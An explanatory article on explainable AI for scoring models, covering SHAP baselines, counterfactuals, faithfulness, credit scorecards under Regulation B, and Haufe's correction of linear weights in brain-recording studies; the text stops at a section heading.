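# What counts as an explanation for different kinds of scoring model

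## Scores, explanations and faithfulness

A scoring model turns a description of a person, a text or a pair of texts into a number. Banks use these scores to decide on loans, employers use them to sort applications, and software developers use them to grade written answers. Often an applicant gets the loan or the interview only if the score is above a cut-off. The people affected see the decision and sometimes the score, and many want to know the reasons for the decision. Researchers who study this question call their field explainable AI, although some of the models are simple enough to work out on paper.

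When a bank in the United States refuses someone a loan, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act obliges it to give reasons, but an applicant who asks why could want different things. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, sorted the possible answers into four styles. The bank could list her features (measured inputs such as income or existing debt) and state how strongly each one counted for or against her. It could state how far a feature would have to differ for the decision to change. It could show her the most similar case in the model's training data. In the paper's example, a driver who missed the cheapest insurance premium learns of an earlier customer of about her age and mileage who had an accident within the year. Or the bank could quote statistics on people of her age or occupation, which describe a group but don't show how the model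 got from her details to her score.

Language models can write sentences alongside a score, so it has become natural to also ask what reasoning led to the score.

Which of these questions has a true answer depends on how the model computes the score.

### Four ways to compute a score

The simplest scoring model multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results:

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

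Here x is the list of the applicant's n features, w is the list of coefficients (or weights), one for each feature, b is a constant that is the same for everybody, and f(x) is the score. The dot product w·x is the sum of each feature multiplied by its coefficient. Each term in the sum belongs to one feature, so a linear model is already divided into named parts.

A support vector machine compares the new case with old ones:

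f(x) = α₁y₁K(s₁, x) + α₂y₂K(s₂, x) + … + αₘyₘK(sₘ, x) + b

The cases s₁ to sₘ are the support vectors, the training cases that the model keeps. For a lender, y is +1 if the past borrower repaid and −1 if not. Training sets α, which determines how much each past case counts. K is the kernel, a function that measures how alike two cases are, and b is again a constant. A score above zero classes the applicant with the borrowers who repaid. Each term now corresponds to a past borrower instead of a feature. The applicant could learn from a term that she resembles a particular person who defaulted, but not in what respect.

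To match a CV with a job advertisement, developers often use a neural network that turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and then take the cosine similarity of the two lists:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The embeddings of the two texts are u and v, and |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. This takes little more arithmetic than a linear model, but the entries of an ordinary embedding have no names; nobody chose the first one to stand for nursing experience. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes a further difficulty. The two embeddings are multiplied together, so the effect of a word in the CV depends on the advertisement. Methods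 built to explain a model with a single input therefore do not suffice, and an explanation has to assign parts of the score to pairs of words, one from each text.

A language model that scores an essay does something different again. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write it as

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

where x is the material to judge, C is the context (usually instructions and scoring criteria), ⊕ joins the two into one prompt, P is the probability function that the language model defines over possible continuations, and E is the resulting evaluation. The arrow stands for generation: the model produces text piece by piece, each piece depending on everything before it, and somewhere in that text is a score. A prompt template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for a step-by-step analysis and then, on a new line, a whole number from 1 to 10.

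The written reasons, or the evidence that the model cites, are its rationale. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) lists the explanation as a separate output from the result. Nothing in the formula links the two the way coefficients link features to a linear score. Gu and colleagues describe one scheme in which a model marks an answer from 1 to 3 on accuracy, coherence, factuality and comprehensiveness, and then gives an overall mark from 1 to 5. Under the prompt, the overall mark should rest on the other four, but the model generates it as text rather than calculating it with an equation. Reasons can affect the score only if they come before it, because they are then part of the text from which the model generates it.

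### Contributions, baselines and SHAP

A contribution is the part of one particular score that an explanation assigns to one feature, word or past case. Even in a linear model, a feature's contribution depends on what the score is compared with. Suppose the model gives 2 points per £1,000 of income and the applicant earns £30,000. Her income term is +60 points. If the average applicant earns £40,000, the average income term is +80, so her income contributes −20 points relative to the average applicant. Both figures are correct, but −20 is more useful to her because she wants to know why she did worse than other people. The case used for comparison is called the baseline.

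For a linear model whose features are independent of one another, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the contribution of feature j as wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]), where E[xⱼ] is the feature's average value. That is the same sum as above: 2 × (30 − 40) = −20. (Their printed formula starts the count from b alone. The contributions add up to the score only if the count starts from the average applicant's score, b plus every coefficient times its feature's average.)

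"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" proposes SHAP, a general method meant for models in which features act jointly. SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The calculation starts from the baseline, switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each switch. Because the change can depend on the order, the calculation repeats this for every order and averages the changes for each feature.

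*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) includes a two-feature example that can be worked out by hand. A removals company uses a model that returns 1 ("hire") for applicants who are both male and good at lifting, and 0 for everyone else. The applicant is a man who lifts well, so his score is 1. The baseline is someone neither male nor good at lifting, who scores 0.

- Switch sex first: the score stays at 0. Then switch lifting: it rises to 1. Lifting gets 1, sex gets 0.
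- Switch lifting first: the score stays at 0. Then switch sex: it rises to 1. Sex gets 1, lifting gets 0.

The averages are ½ and ½, and they add up to 1, the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline's. Ten features can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so programs usually sample the orders or use a shortcut.

The next example keeps the same model and applicant and changes only the baseline. In Merrick and Taly's imagined population, 10% of applicants are neither male nor good lifters, 40% are men who lift badly, and 50% are men who lift well.

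| Baseline | Baseline score | Contribution of being male | Contribution of lifting well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not male, lifts badly | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Male, lifts badly | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Male, lifts well | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the population | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The last row is the average of the other three, weighted by 10%, 40% and 50%. Being male drops from half of the explanation to a tenth because most people in the comparison group are men. All the rows are correct, but a stated contribution is incomplete without its baseline, and a company could play down the role of sex by choosing a suitable comparison group.

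The second choice is how to fill in the features that have not yet been switched. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses values that are likely given the features already switched. Merrick and Taly test this on a cruder model, which recommends every man and nobody else. The average score in their population is 0.9, and every good lifter in it is male, so learning that an applicant lifts well raises his expected score to 1, as does learning that he is male. The method therefore divides the increase equally, giving 0.05 to each feature, although the model does not use lifting. If the absent features instead take values drawn from the whole population, regardless of what has been switched, sex gets 0.10 and lifting gets 0, and only this answer is useful to someone who suspects sex discrimination.

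LIME and integrated gradients also come up often. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of a case, gets the model's score for each, and fits a small linear model to those scores, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which moves from the baseline to the actual case in small steps along a straight line and credits each feature with the change in score that its own movement causes.

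Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when the baseline is fixed. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, which are both 0 in the baseline and are 1 and 3 in the actual case. Integrated gradients assigns the whole score to the number that ends at 1, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual case, while Shapley values give each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective".

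### One score, the whole model, and what would have changed it

All of these are local explanations, meaning that they explain one score. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all cases. In a linear model, the list of coefficients is global and the contributions to one applicant's score are local. The two can differ on which features matter, as Ribeiro and colleagues stress. For example, a past bankruptcy may have the largest coefficient in a credit model but contribute nothing to the refusal of an applicant who, like the baseline, has never been bankrupt.

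A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the result to change, without using contributions. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who learns that the lender refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and would have offered it if her income had been £45,000. Anyone who can run the model on altered inputs can check such a statement, whatever formula the model uses.

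One refusal has many counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues favour small changes, but they add that the smallest is not always the most helpful and that several different counterfactuals may help a person more. Their definition also holds all other variables constant, although in practice variables rarely change alone. A new job with a higher salary, for example, also resets the length of employment. Recourse is a change the applicant could make that would reverse the decision, so a counterfactual that requires her to be ten years older does not provide it.

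### Explanations from inside the calculation and from outside

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, separate transparent models, which people can understand directly, from models that need a further technique to explain them after the fact. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction in *Explainability of Large Language Models*. Lundberg and Lee write, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". For a linear model, the explanation can simply be the terms of the sum.

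People may not understand an explanation even when it is read directly off the calculation. The terms of a support vector machine and the products inside a cosine are also exact parts of the score, but most people could not use them. Ribeiro and colleagues note that even a linear model becomes unreadable when hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly.

SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients are separate procedures that someone runs on a finished model, and their explanations of it can be wrong. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model has no access to the internal process that generated its answer. If they are right, the model's rationale for a score also needs checking, although it can look like a direct report of that process because the same model wrote the score.

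### Faithful, plausible, useful

The standard terms for that check come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which insists on separating two terms that researchers had been using loosely. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the score, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper illustrates the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction. That may be worse than no explanation, since the judge will rely on it.

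People therefore cannot establish that an explanation is faithful by judging whether it seems right, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Researchers have to intervene instead, for example by deleting the words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the score changes. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same demand to models advertised as "inherently interpretable", and treat that label as a claim that needs proof. They also expect every method to fail sometimes. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out and will not match the model on some inputs, so it is more sensible to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which cases.

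An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, defines an explanation's utility as whether it helps a person achieve a goal, such as making a more accurate decision. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon do better at their task because they distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though all the highlights misrepresent how the model reached its answers.

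Herrewijnen and colleagues, however, hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The two positions are compatible, because whether an explanation needs to be faithful depends on what the recipient wants to do with it. A clerk who only has to decide whether to trust a score could benefit from the punctuation trick, but the refused applicant could not. If the bank tells her that her income was the problem when the score depended on her debts, she may spend a year earning more and be refused again. A faithful printout of four hundred kernel values would not help her either.

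## A credit scorecard and its reasons for refusal

Most linear models that lenders use are logistic regressions, which estimate the probability that a borrower will default. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) reports that about 54% of European banks were using AI for credit scoring by November 2024, but logistic regression and closely related models still dominate the modelling of default, mainly because people can interpret them. Lenders often turn the regression into a scorecard, a table of points that a clerk could add up by hand.

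### From log-odds to points

A weighted sum can come out at any value, while a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. Logistic regression gets round this by using the sum to predict the log-odds. If p is the probability that a borrower repays, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where ln is the natural logarithm. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying has odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. Raising feature xⱼ by one unit adds wⱼ to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e to the power wⱼ.

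*Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues, 2020) describes a scorecard built from public data on 10,459 customers who had applied for a credit line secured on their homes. The model predicts whether a customer fell more than 90 days behind on payments within 24 months. The researchers used an algorithm to divide each feature into bands, then corrected some of the bands by hand. They replaced each band with its weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the band's share of the customers who fell behind and its share of those who didn't. A band equally common in both groups gets 0. They fitted a logistic regression to these values and kept 16 features.

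The last step is a change of scale. Bücker and colleagues set 500 points to mean odds of 50 to 1 that the customer keeps up with payments, and made every 20 extra points double the odds:

score = 500 + 20 × log₂(odds / 50) ≈ 387 + 28.9 × ln(odds)

The log-odds is a sum, so multiplying it by 28.9 multiplies each feature's term by 28.9, which gives that feature's points. Here are some rows of the points table, rounded to whole numbers.

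| Feature | Band | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | everybody | 385 |
| Share of revolving credit in use | over 59.4% | −13 |
| | 26.3% to 59.4% | −3 |
| | up to 26.3% | 8 |
| Average age of credit accounts | up to 59.3 months | −13 |
| | 59.3 to 80.4 months | 0 |
| | over 80.4 months | 8 |
| Credit inquiries in the last six months | 7 or more | −15 |
| | 2 to 6 | −3 |
| | 0 or 1 | 2 |

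A customer who uses 70% of her available credit loses 13 points for it, and one who uses 20% gains 8. This 21-point difference slightly more than doubles the odds, whatever the customers' other features are. Anyone with the table can check that removing the −13 from the first customer's total leaves exactly the score from her other features.

The starting score of 385 also makes sense, because it corresponds to odds of about 0.93 to 1, or a 52% chance of default, which is the default rate in the whole data set. The other points move a customer up or down from there.

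In the same scorecard, a customer with 12 or 13 revolving accounts that carry a balance loses 25 points, but a customer with 14 or more loses only 9. Each of these bands holds about 1% of the customers, so the difference may well be due to chance. For a customer with 13 accounts, the −25 is exactly what the model added to her score for this variable, but it would be a poor guide to how risky she is.

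Bücker and colleagues describe a worse case, in which lenders have often added a second debtor to a loan when the first looked too weak to repay it alone. Loans with two debtors can therefore default more often in the historical data, and a model trained on that data would raise an applicant's score if the second debtor dropped out. The points for that feature would be exact, but no sensible lender would want to act on them.

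Bücker and colleagues compared the scorecard with gradient boosting (a method that adds up many small decision trees), support vector machines and other methods. The more complex models separated defaulters from other customers only slightly better. The researchers attribute the small difference partly to the simple structure of the data and partly to the careful preparation of the bands by hand. They expect machine learning to have a larger advantage on richer data, such as bank transactions.

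### What a coefficient does to a probability

A given number of points always multiplies the odds by the same factor, but most people think in probabilities, and the effect on the probability depends on the customer's starting probability. With a coefficient of 0.7, raising the feature by one unit roughly doubles the odds, since e to the power 0.7 is about 2.

| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after | Change |
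|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 38 | 0.97 | +0.02 |

Adding 0.7 to the log-odds roughly doubles the odds. It doesn't add 70% to the probability, nor does it always double it. A probability of 0.05 nearly doubles, but 0.95 can't, because twice 0.95 is more than 1. The effect of losing points also depends on the starting score. On Bücker and colleagues' scale, falling from 500 to 480 raises the chance of default from about 2% to 4%, while falling from 400 to 380 raises it from 39% to 56%.

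The difference matters when a probability is close to a cut-off. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, a 2024 paper by Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues from the AI conference IJCAI, gives the example of Alice, whose risk is 0.10, and Bob, whose risk is 0.25. The model classes anyone at 0.5 or above as high-risk. Both learn that one feature has a coefficient of 1.61, which multiplies the odds by 5. If the feature rises by one unit, Alice's odds go from 0.111 to 0.556 and her risk to 0.357, so she stays low-risk. Bob's risk goes to 0.625, so he becomes high-risk. They got the same explanation, and neither could have seen that the results would differ without converting the odds to probabilities.

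Dervovic and colleagues then tested whether specialists could do this kind of reasoning. They invited 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their firm, the bank JP Morgan, to fill in a questionnaire. Forty-six responded, and the analysis covers the 36 who completed the training examples and answered more than 35% of the test scenarios.

Each scenario gave the coefficients of two models with two features each, an input, and both models' outputs for it. It then changed one feature, and participants had to say whether each output would rise or fall, and by how much (about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, or "don't know"). There were three training scenarios and six test scenarios. One model was a logistic regression. The other was a linearised version of it, which replaces the S-shaped curve between log-odds and probability with three straight lines: flat at 0, sloping, and flat at 1. On the sloping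 line, a coefficient always adds the same amount to the probability. For Alice and Bob that amount would be 0.31, giving risks of 0.41 and 0.56.

Participants were slightly better at predicting the direction of the change with the linearised model (95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates: 3 to 16 percentage points). A small gap is to be expected, since the sign of a coefficient gives the direction in both models. The gap was larger for the size of the change (23 to 50 points). Most answers about size were right with the linearised model. With the logistic model, only a few were right, and the most common response was "don't know", followed by wrong answers. Yet most participants said that neither model was easier to use, while 13 preferred the linearised one and one preferred the logistic one.

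The study is small, and all the participants were volunteers from one bank. A bigger limitation is that the researchers did not tell them what kind of model the coefficients came from. Someone who knows that a model is logistic can work out the answer exactly with a calculator, so specialists may still be able to use log-odds. But the results show that a list of coefficients is not enough by itself, even for people who build models for a living, and an ordinary borrower would probably do no better.

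Linearising hardly affected how well the models ranked people across about eight public credit and bankruptcy data sets, but it rounds risks of 7% or less down to 0 and risks of 93% or more up to 1. On loans from Lending Club, about 80% of the predictions from two of the linearised models were rounded to 0 or 1 in this way. A lender whose customers mostly have a low risk of default could no longer tell a 1% risk from a 6% risk, which it needs to do to set a price.

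None of this affects the decision, because more points always mean a higher probability of repayment. A lender can therefore apply its cut-off to the points and compare features in points. Problems arise when someone converts a feature's contribution into a probability.

### What Regulation B requires

A US lender must give a refused applicant reasons, but these need not include any numbers for her features. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* reprints part of the Senate report on the Act's 1976 amendments. According to the report, the requirement is meant to make lenders less inclined to discriminate, because they know they must explain their decisions, and to show applicants where their credit falls short. In one of the report's examples, an applicant learns that the reason was her "short residence in the area".

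The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, implements the Act through Regulation B. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender that refuses a completed application to notify the applicant within 30 days. The lender must either give specific reasons or tell her she has a right to ask for them. The reasons must be the principal ones, and saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

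The official interpretation, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, fills in the details. It uses the word "factor" for what is here a feature. The first five comments on paragraph 9(b)(2) are the ones that matter for a scorecard:

- Comment 1 sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- Comment 2 requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
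- Comment 3 lets the lender leave out how or why a factor hurt the applicant. "Length of residence" will do, without "too short".
- Comment 4 limits the reasons to factors that the scoring system actually scored, and forbids the lender to leave out any principal reason. The lender must give the real reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness.
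- Comment 5 leaves the choice of method to the lender and describes two acceptable ones.

Comments 2 and 4 in effect legally require reasons to be faithful, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) read the regulation this way in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. A lender breaks the rule by giving a plausible reason that played no part in the score. The requirement that reasons be useful is much weaker. The Senate's example told the applicant that her period of residence was short, but comment 3 lets the lender leave out the word "short".

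Sometimes the applicant can guess the missing word. Few people, for example, will think they have lived at their address too long. But if the letter to the customer with 13 revolving accounts lists "number of revolving accounts with a balance", she cannot learn from it that she would score 18 points more with 11 accounts and 16 points more with 14.

The lender may also use another company's score as one of its features. Bücker and colleagues' scorecard includes an external risk estimate, worth from −11 to 14 points. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a consumer's credit score to disclose the key factors that lowered it. Under Comment 9, this disclosure does not satisfy the duty to give specific reasons for the refusal. A letter can therefore contain two lists that the reader has to keep apart, one about the credit score and one about the lender's decision.

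The CFPB's *Regulation B Sample Form* (2022) includes a model letter for applicants refused by a scoring system. It introduces the list of reasons with the words "The reasons you did not score well compared with other applicants were". This wording uses other applicants as the baseline but does not specify which ones.

### Two permitted methods and two leading reasons

The two methods in comment 5 differ on this point. Both compare the applicant's points for each feature with an average and pick the features where she falls furthest below it. One, called the cut-off method here, uses the average of applicants whose total was at or slightly above the minimum passing score. The other, called the all-applicant method, uses the average of all applicants.

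Suppose a lender uses a scorecard with three features and a cut-off of 100 points. An applicant scores 65 in total, so the lender refuses her.

| Feature | Applicant's points | Average near the cut-off | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 40 | 10 | 55 | 25 |
| Debt | 25 | 40 | 15 | 42 | 17 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 22 | 12 | 24 | 14 |
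| Total | 65 | 102 | 37 | 121 | 56 |

The cut-off method puts debt first and payment history last, while the all-applicant method puts payment history first. If the lender gives two reasons, its letter will list debt and length of credit history under the first method, or payment history and debt under the second. Her features, the points table and the decision are the same in both cases, and Regulation B permits both answers.

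The two columns of averages explain the reversal. Applicants who only just pass have 15 points fewer for payment history than applicants in general, but only 2 fewer for each of the other features. Switching from the cut-off method to the all-applicant method therefore adds 15 to every refused applicant's payment-history shortfall and 2 to each of the other two. This pushes payment history up the list of reasons in all of the lender's letters.

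There is a case for each baseline. The cut-off method is closer to what a refused applicant wants to know, which is why other people got the loan and she didn't. Its shortfalls add up to the gap between her score and a passing one, so at least one of them is always positive. The all-applicant method doesn't guarantee this. If a strict lender refuses most people, the average applicant might have 90 points, and someone refused with 95 would be above average overall. Her letter would list the features on which she was below average, although these don't account for the refusal.

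On the other hand, people who only just pass tend to have weaknesses of their own. In the example they have poor payment histories, so the cut-off method makes the applicant's poor payment history look less important than a comparison with a typical applicant would. Some may also have reached 100 points with good payment histories and large debts, and others with poor histories and small debts, so the group's average may not resemble anyone in it. A "principal reason", like any contribution, is therefore incomplete unless its baseline is stated.

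Comment 5 also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one. Because the two methods can disagree about the leading reason, this gives lenders considerable discretion. None of the five comments requires a lender to tell the applicant which method it used.

She can't learn from either list what would get her the loan. She needs 35 more points. Raising her debt points to the cut-off average of 40 would bring her total to 80, and the lender would refuse her again. It would also refuse her if she raised both debt and length of credit history to their cut-off averages, for a total of 92, or only payment history to the all-applicant average, for a total of 90. She would pass with payment history and debt both at their all-applicant averages, for a total of 107. These sums assume that she can simply acquire the points, and they don't show whether acting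 on a reason would work in practice.

### The same figures as SHAP values

The all-applicant method is much older than SHAP, but on a linear model with independent features it gives the same numbers with the sign reversed. Write the applicant's points for feature j as wⱼxⱼ. The average points are then wⱼE[xⱼ], and the shortfall is

wⱼE[xⱼ] − wⱼxⱼ = −wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ])

Apart from the minus sign, this is Lundberg and Lee's formula for the feature's SHAP value. In the example, the SHAP values are −25 for payment history, −17 for debt and −14 for length of credit history. They add up to −56, which is the applicant's 65 points minus the average of 121.

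The order in which SHAP switches the features makes no difference here, because switching feature j changes the score by wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]) whichever features have already been switched. The starting points cancel out, because every applicant gets them. The argument also works for a scorecard with bands, provided that xⱼ stands for the value given to the band and not for the raw measurement. (Correlated features complicate both the match with SHAP and the meaning of the weights.)

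Bücker and colleagues explain scorecard results by comparing a customer's points for each feature with the average in the training data. For the share of revolving credit in use, the average is about −0.2 points, so a customer with −13 points is 12.8 points below average.

The cut-off method is the same calculation with a different baseline, the average applicant near the cut-off. Someone who replaces a lender's reason-selection rule with SHAP therefore still has to choose between the two baselines in comment 5, or find another. Checking for faithfulness won't determine which baseline to use, because both columns of shortfalls are exact. Shanklin and colleagues argue more generally that requiring faithfulness doesn't determine which comparisons an explanation has to get right, and that the choice must be justified by the setting in which people use the explanation. They apply this argument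 to a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting reasons by their average Shapley contribution, and find that the purpose and form of the notice support some of the procedure's choices but leave others unresolved.

In models that are not additive, the baseline matters at least as much and the arithmetic is harder. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) uses the example of a credit-card model that approves anyone whose predicted probability of default is at most 0.25. The baseline is an artificial applicant placed at the 75th percentile of every feature, with a default probability of 0.016. For one declined applicant, the age of her credit was by far the most important reason. The number of recent inquiries came second, accounting for about 31% of the difference between her prediction and the baseline's. Her average balance was very different from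 the baseline's but contributed little, because the model hardly responds to that feature.

This baseline is neither of the two in comment 5. An applicant exactly at the cut-off has repayment odds of 3 to 1, while the artificial applicant has odds of about 62 to 1. The resulting reasons explain why the declined applicant is not an excellent customer, which may not be why she scored below the cut-off.

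*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) stays closer to the cut-off method by using real applicants from a band of passing scores as baselines. It sorts the features of a model built from decision trees into six blocks, such as revolving credit, and swaps whole blocks between the refused applicant and a passing one. Six blocks give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so each comparison requires running the model 64 times. The paper considers two ways of choosing the passing applicants and notes that the Shapley calculation gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

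A scorecard also makes it easier to name the reason for a refusal. The points for a block of features are the sum of the points for the features in it, so a lender can group them for the letter and split them up again if the applicant asks. With the tree model, a block's contribution generally differs from the sum of its features' separate contributions. The letter has to give a specific reason, but a bad result for revolving credit doesn't show whether the applicant's balance was too high or her limit too low.

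### The rules on complex models since 2025

In 2022 the CFPB told lenders using such models that an algorithm's complexity did not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons (Circular 2022-03). The agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* records, along with Circular 2023-03 on the proper use of the sample forms.

The circulars were guidance on how to apply the regulation. The regulation still requires specific principal reasons, and the official interpretation still contains all the comments described above, including the rule that reasons must describe factors actually scored. Neither makes an exception for complex models. A lender that replaces its scorecard with a neural network has the same duty but no longer has the CFPB's statement of how that duty applies to the network.

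The CFPB amended Regulation B twice in 2026, and neither amendment changes the reasons that lenders owe to refused applicants. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises both. The 22 April rule removed liability for lending policies that have a discriminatory effect, narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted credit programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups. It took effect on 21 July, according to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The 1 May rule concerns the data that lenders collect about small-business loans. It drops the reasons for denial from that data, but not from the letter to the applicant.

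The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued over the April rule on 29 October 2026. According to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, their case challenges the three changes about discrimination, so it does not concern the duty to give reasons.

Some states are adding their own duties. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes. An applicant could then find out that the bank had the wrong figure for her debt, but she would also need the points table to see how many points she lost because of the mistake.

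## When linear weights mislead: brain recordings and word vectors

The points on a scorecard describe exactly how it computes a score, but people also read weights as facts about the world. They assume that a feature with a large weight must be related to the outcome, which can be false even when the model's predictions are perfect. This mistake matters a lot in brain research, where scientists often care more about what a model's weights seem to show than about its predictions.

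In a typical study, electrodes on the scalp or an fMRI scanner record activity at many places at once. Each stream of measurements, called a channel, is a feature in a linear model that learns to tell, for example, whether the person was imagining moving their left hand or their right. The scientists draw the weights on a map of the brain and assume that the places with large weights are involved in the task. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place.

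### A channel with a large weight and no signal

In their simplest example, channel 1 records the signal of interest, s, plus some noise, d, such as the heartbeat. Channel 2 records the noise alone:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Suppose the signal is 1 for the right hand and −1 for the left, and the noise is 1 or −1 at random. Four cases are then equally likely.

| Signal | Noise | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 1 minus channel 2 |
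|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Channel 1 alone leaves the two middle cases undecided, and channel 2 alone is useless. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal every time, so the best weights are (1, −1). These weights describe the model exactly, since the score falls by 1 if channel 2 rises by 1. But reading the size of each weight as the strength of the signal in that channel would wrongly suggest that both channels carry it equally.

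Channel 2 is a suppressor variable, a feature that has no relation to the outcome by itself but improves predictions because the model can use it to remove noise from another feature. (Definitions vary, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes that some of them contradict each other.)

A suppressor can have the largest weight. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the channel without the signal has twice the weight of the other channel in the best solution. Its correlation with the condition is only 0.04, compared with 0.83 for the other channel and 0.92 for the two combined. Looking only at the features with the largest weights would therefore make the mistake worse.

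### Haufe's correction

The remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the channels. The covariance of two channels is the average product of their distances from their means. Both means are 0 in the table, so the covariance of channel 1 with itself is (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2. For channel 2 with itself it is 1, and for the two channels with each other it is (2 + 0 + 0 + 2)/4 = 1. The matrix is therefore [[2, 1], [1, 1]], and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives

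- channel 1: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1
- channel 2: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The result, (1, 0), lists each channel's covariance with the model's score and shows that the signal is in channel 1. Channel 2 gets 0 because the model has subtracted the noise, so the score no longer varies with the noise.

The general formula is A = ΣₓWΣₛ⁻¹, where W contains the weights, Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the channels and Σₛ is that of the model's outputs. With one output, Σₛ is a single number that only rescales A.

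The formula assumes that each channel is a multiple of the model's output plus noise that is uncorrelated with that output. Whether the result shows the real signal depends on how well the model has extracted it. A poor model might use only channel 1, with weights (1, 0). The correction turns these into (2, 1), so channel 2 appears to carry some signal, although it carries none and the model doesn't use it. This happens because the model's output still contains noise, and channel 2 varies with that noise. Haufe and colleagues therefore suggest checking a model's accuracy before interpreting its corrected map.

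The correction also can't separate brain processes that tend to occur together, so a map of one will include channels that record the other. For a model fitted by ordinary least squares, the corrected weights are proportional to each channel's covariance with the true condition, which anyone could calculate without fitting a model.

Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on 100 simulated data sets with 64 channels each, in which they knew where the signal was. The raw weights of a logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true map. The correlation was 0.76 with a penalty on large weights and 0.65 with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. Researchers often use the latter to make a model easier to read, but it doesn't reliably remove suppressors, because accurate prediction may depend on them. After correction, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99.

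The correction is now available in MNE-Python, a standard toolbox for brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses it because raw weights partly serve to cancel noise.

### What explanation methods do with suppressors

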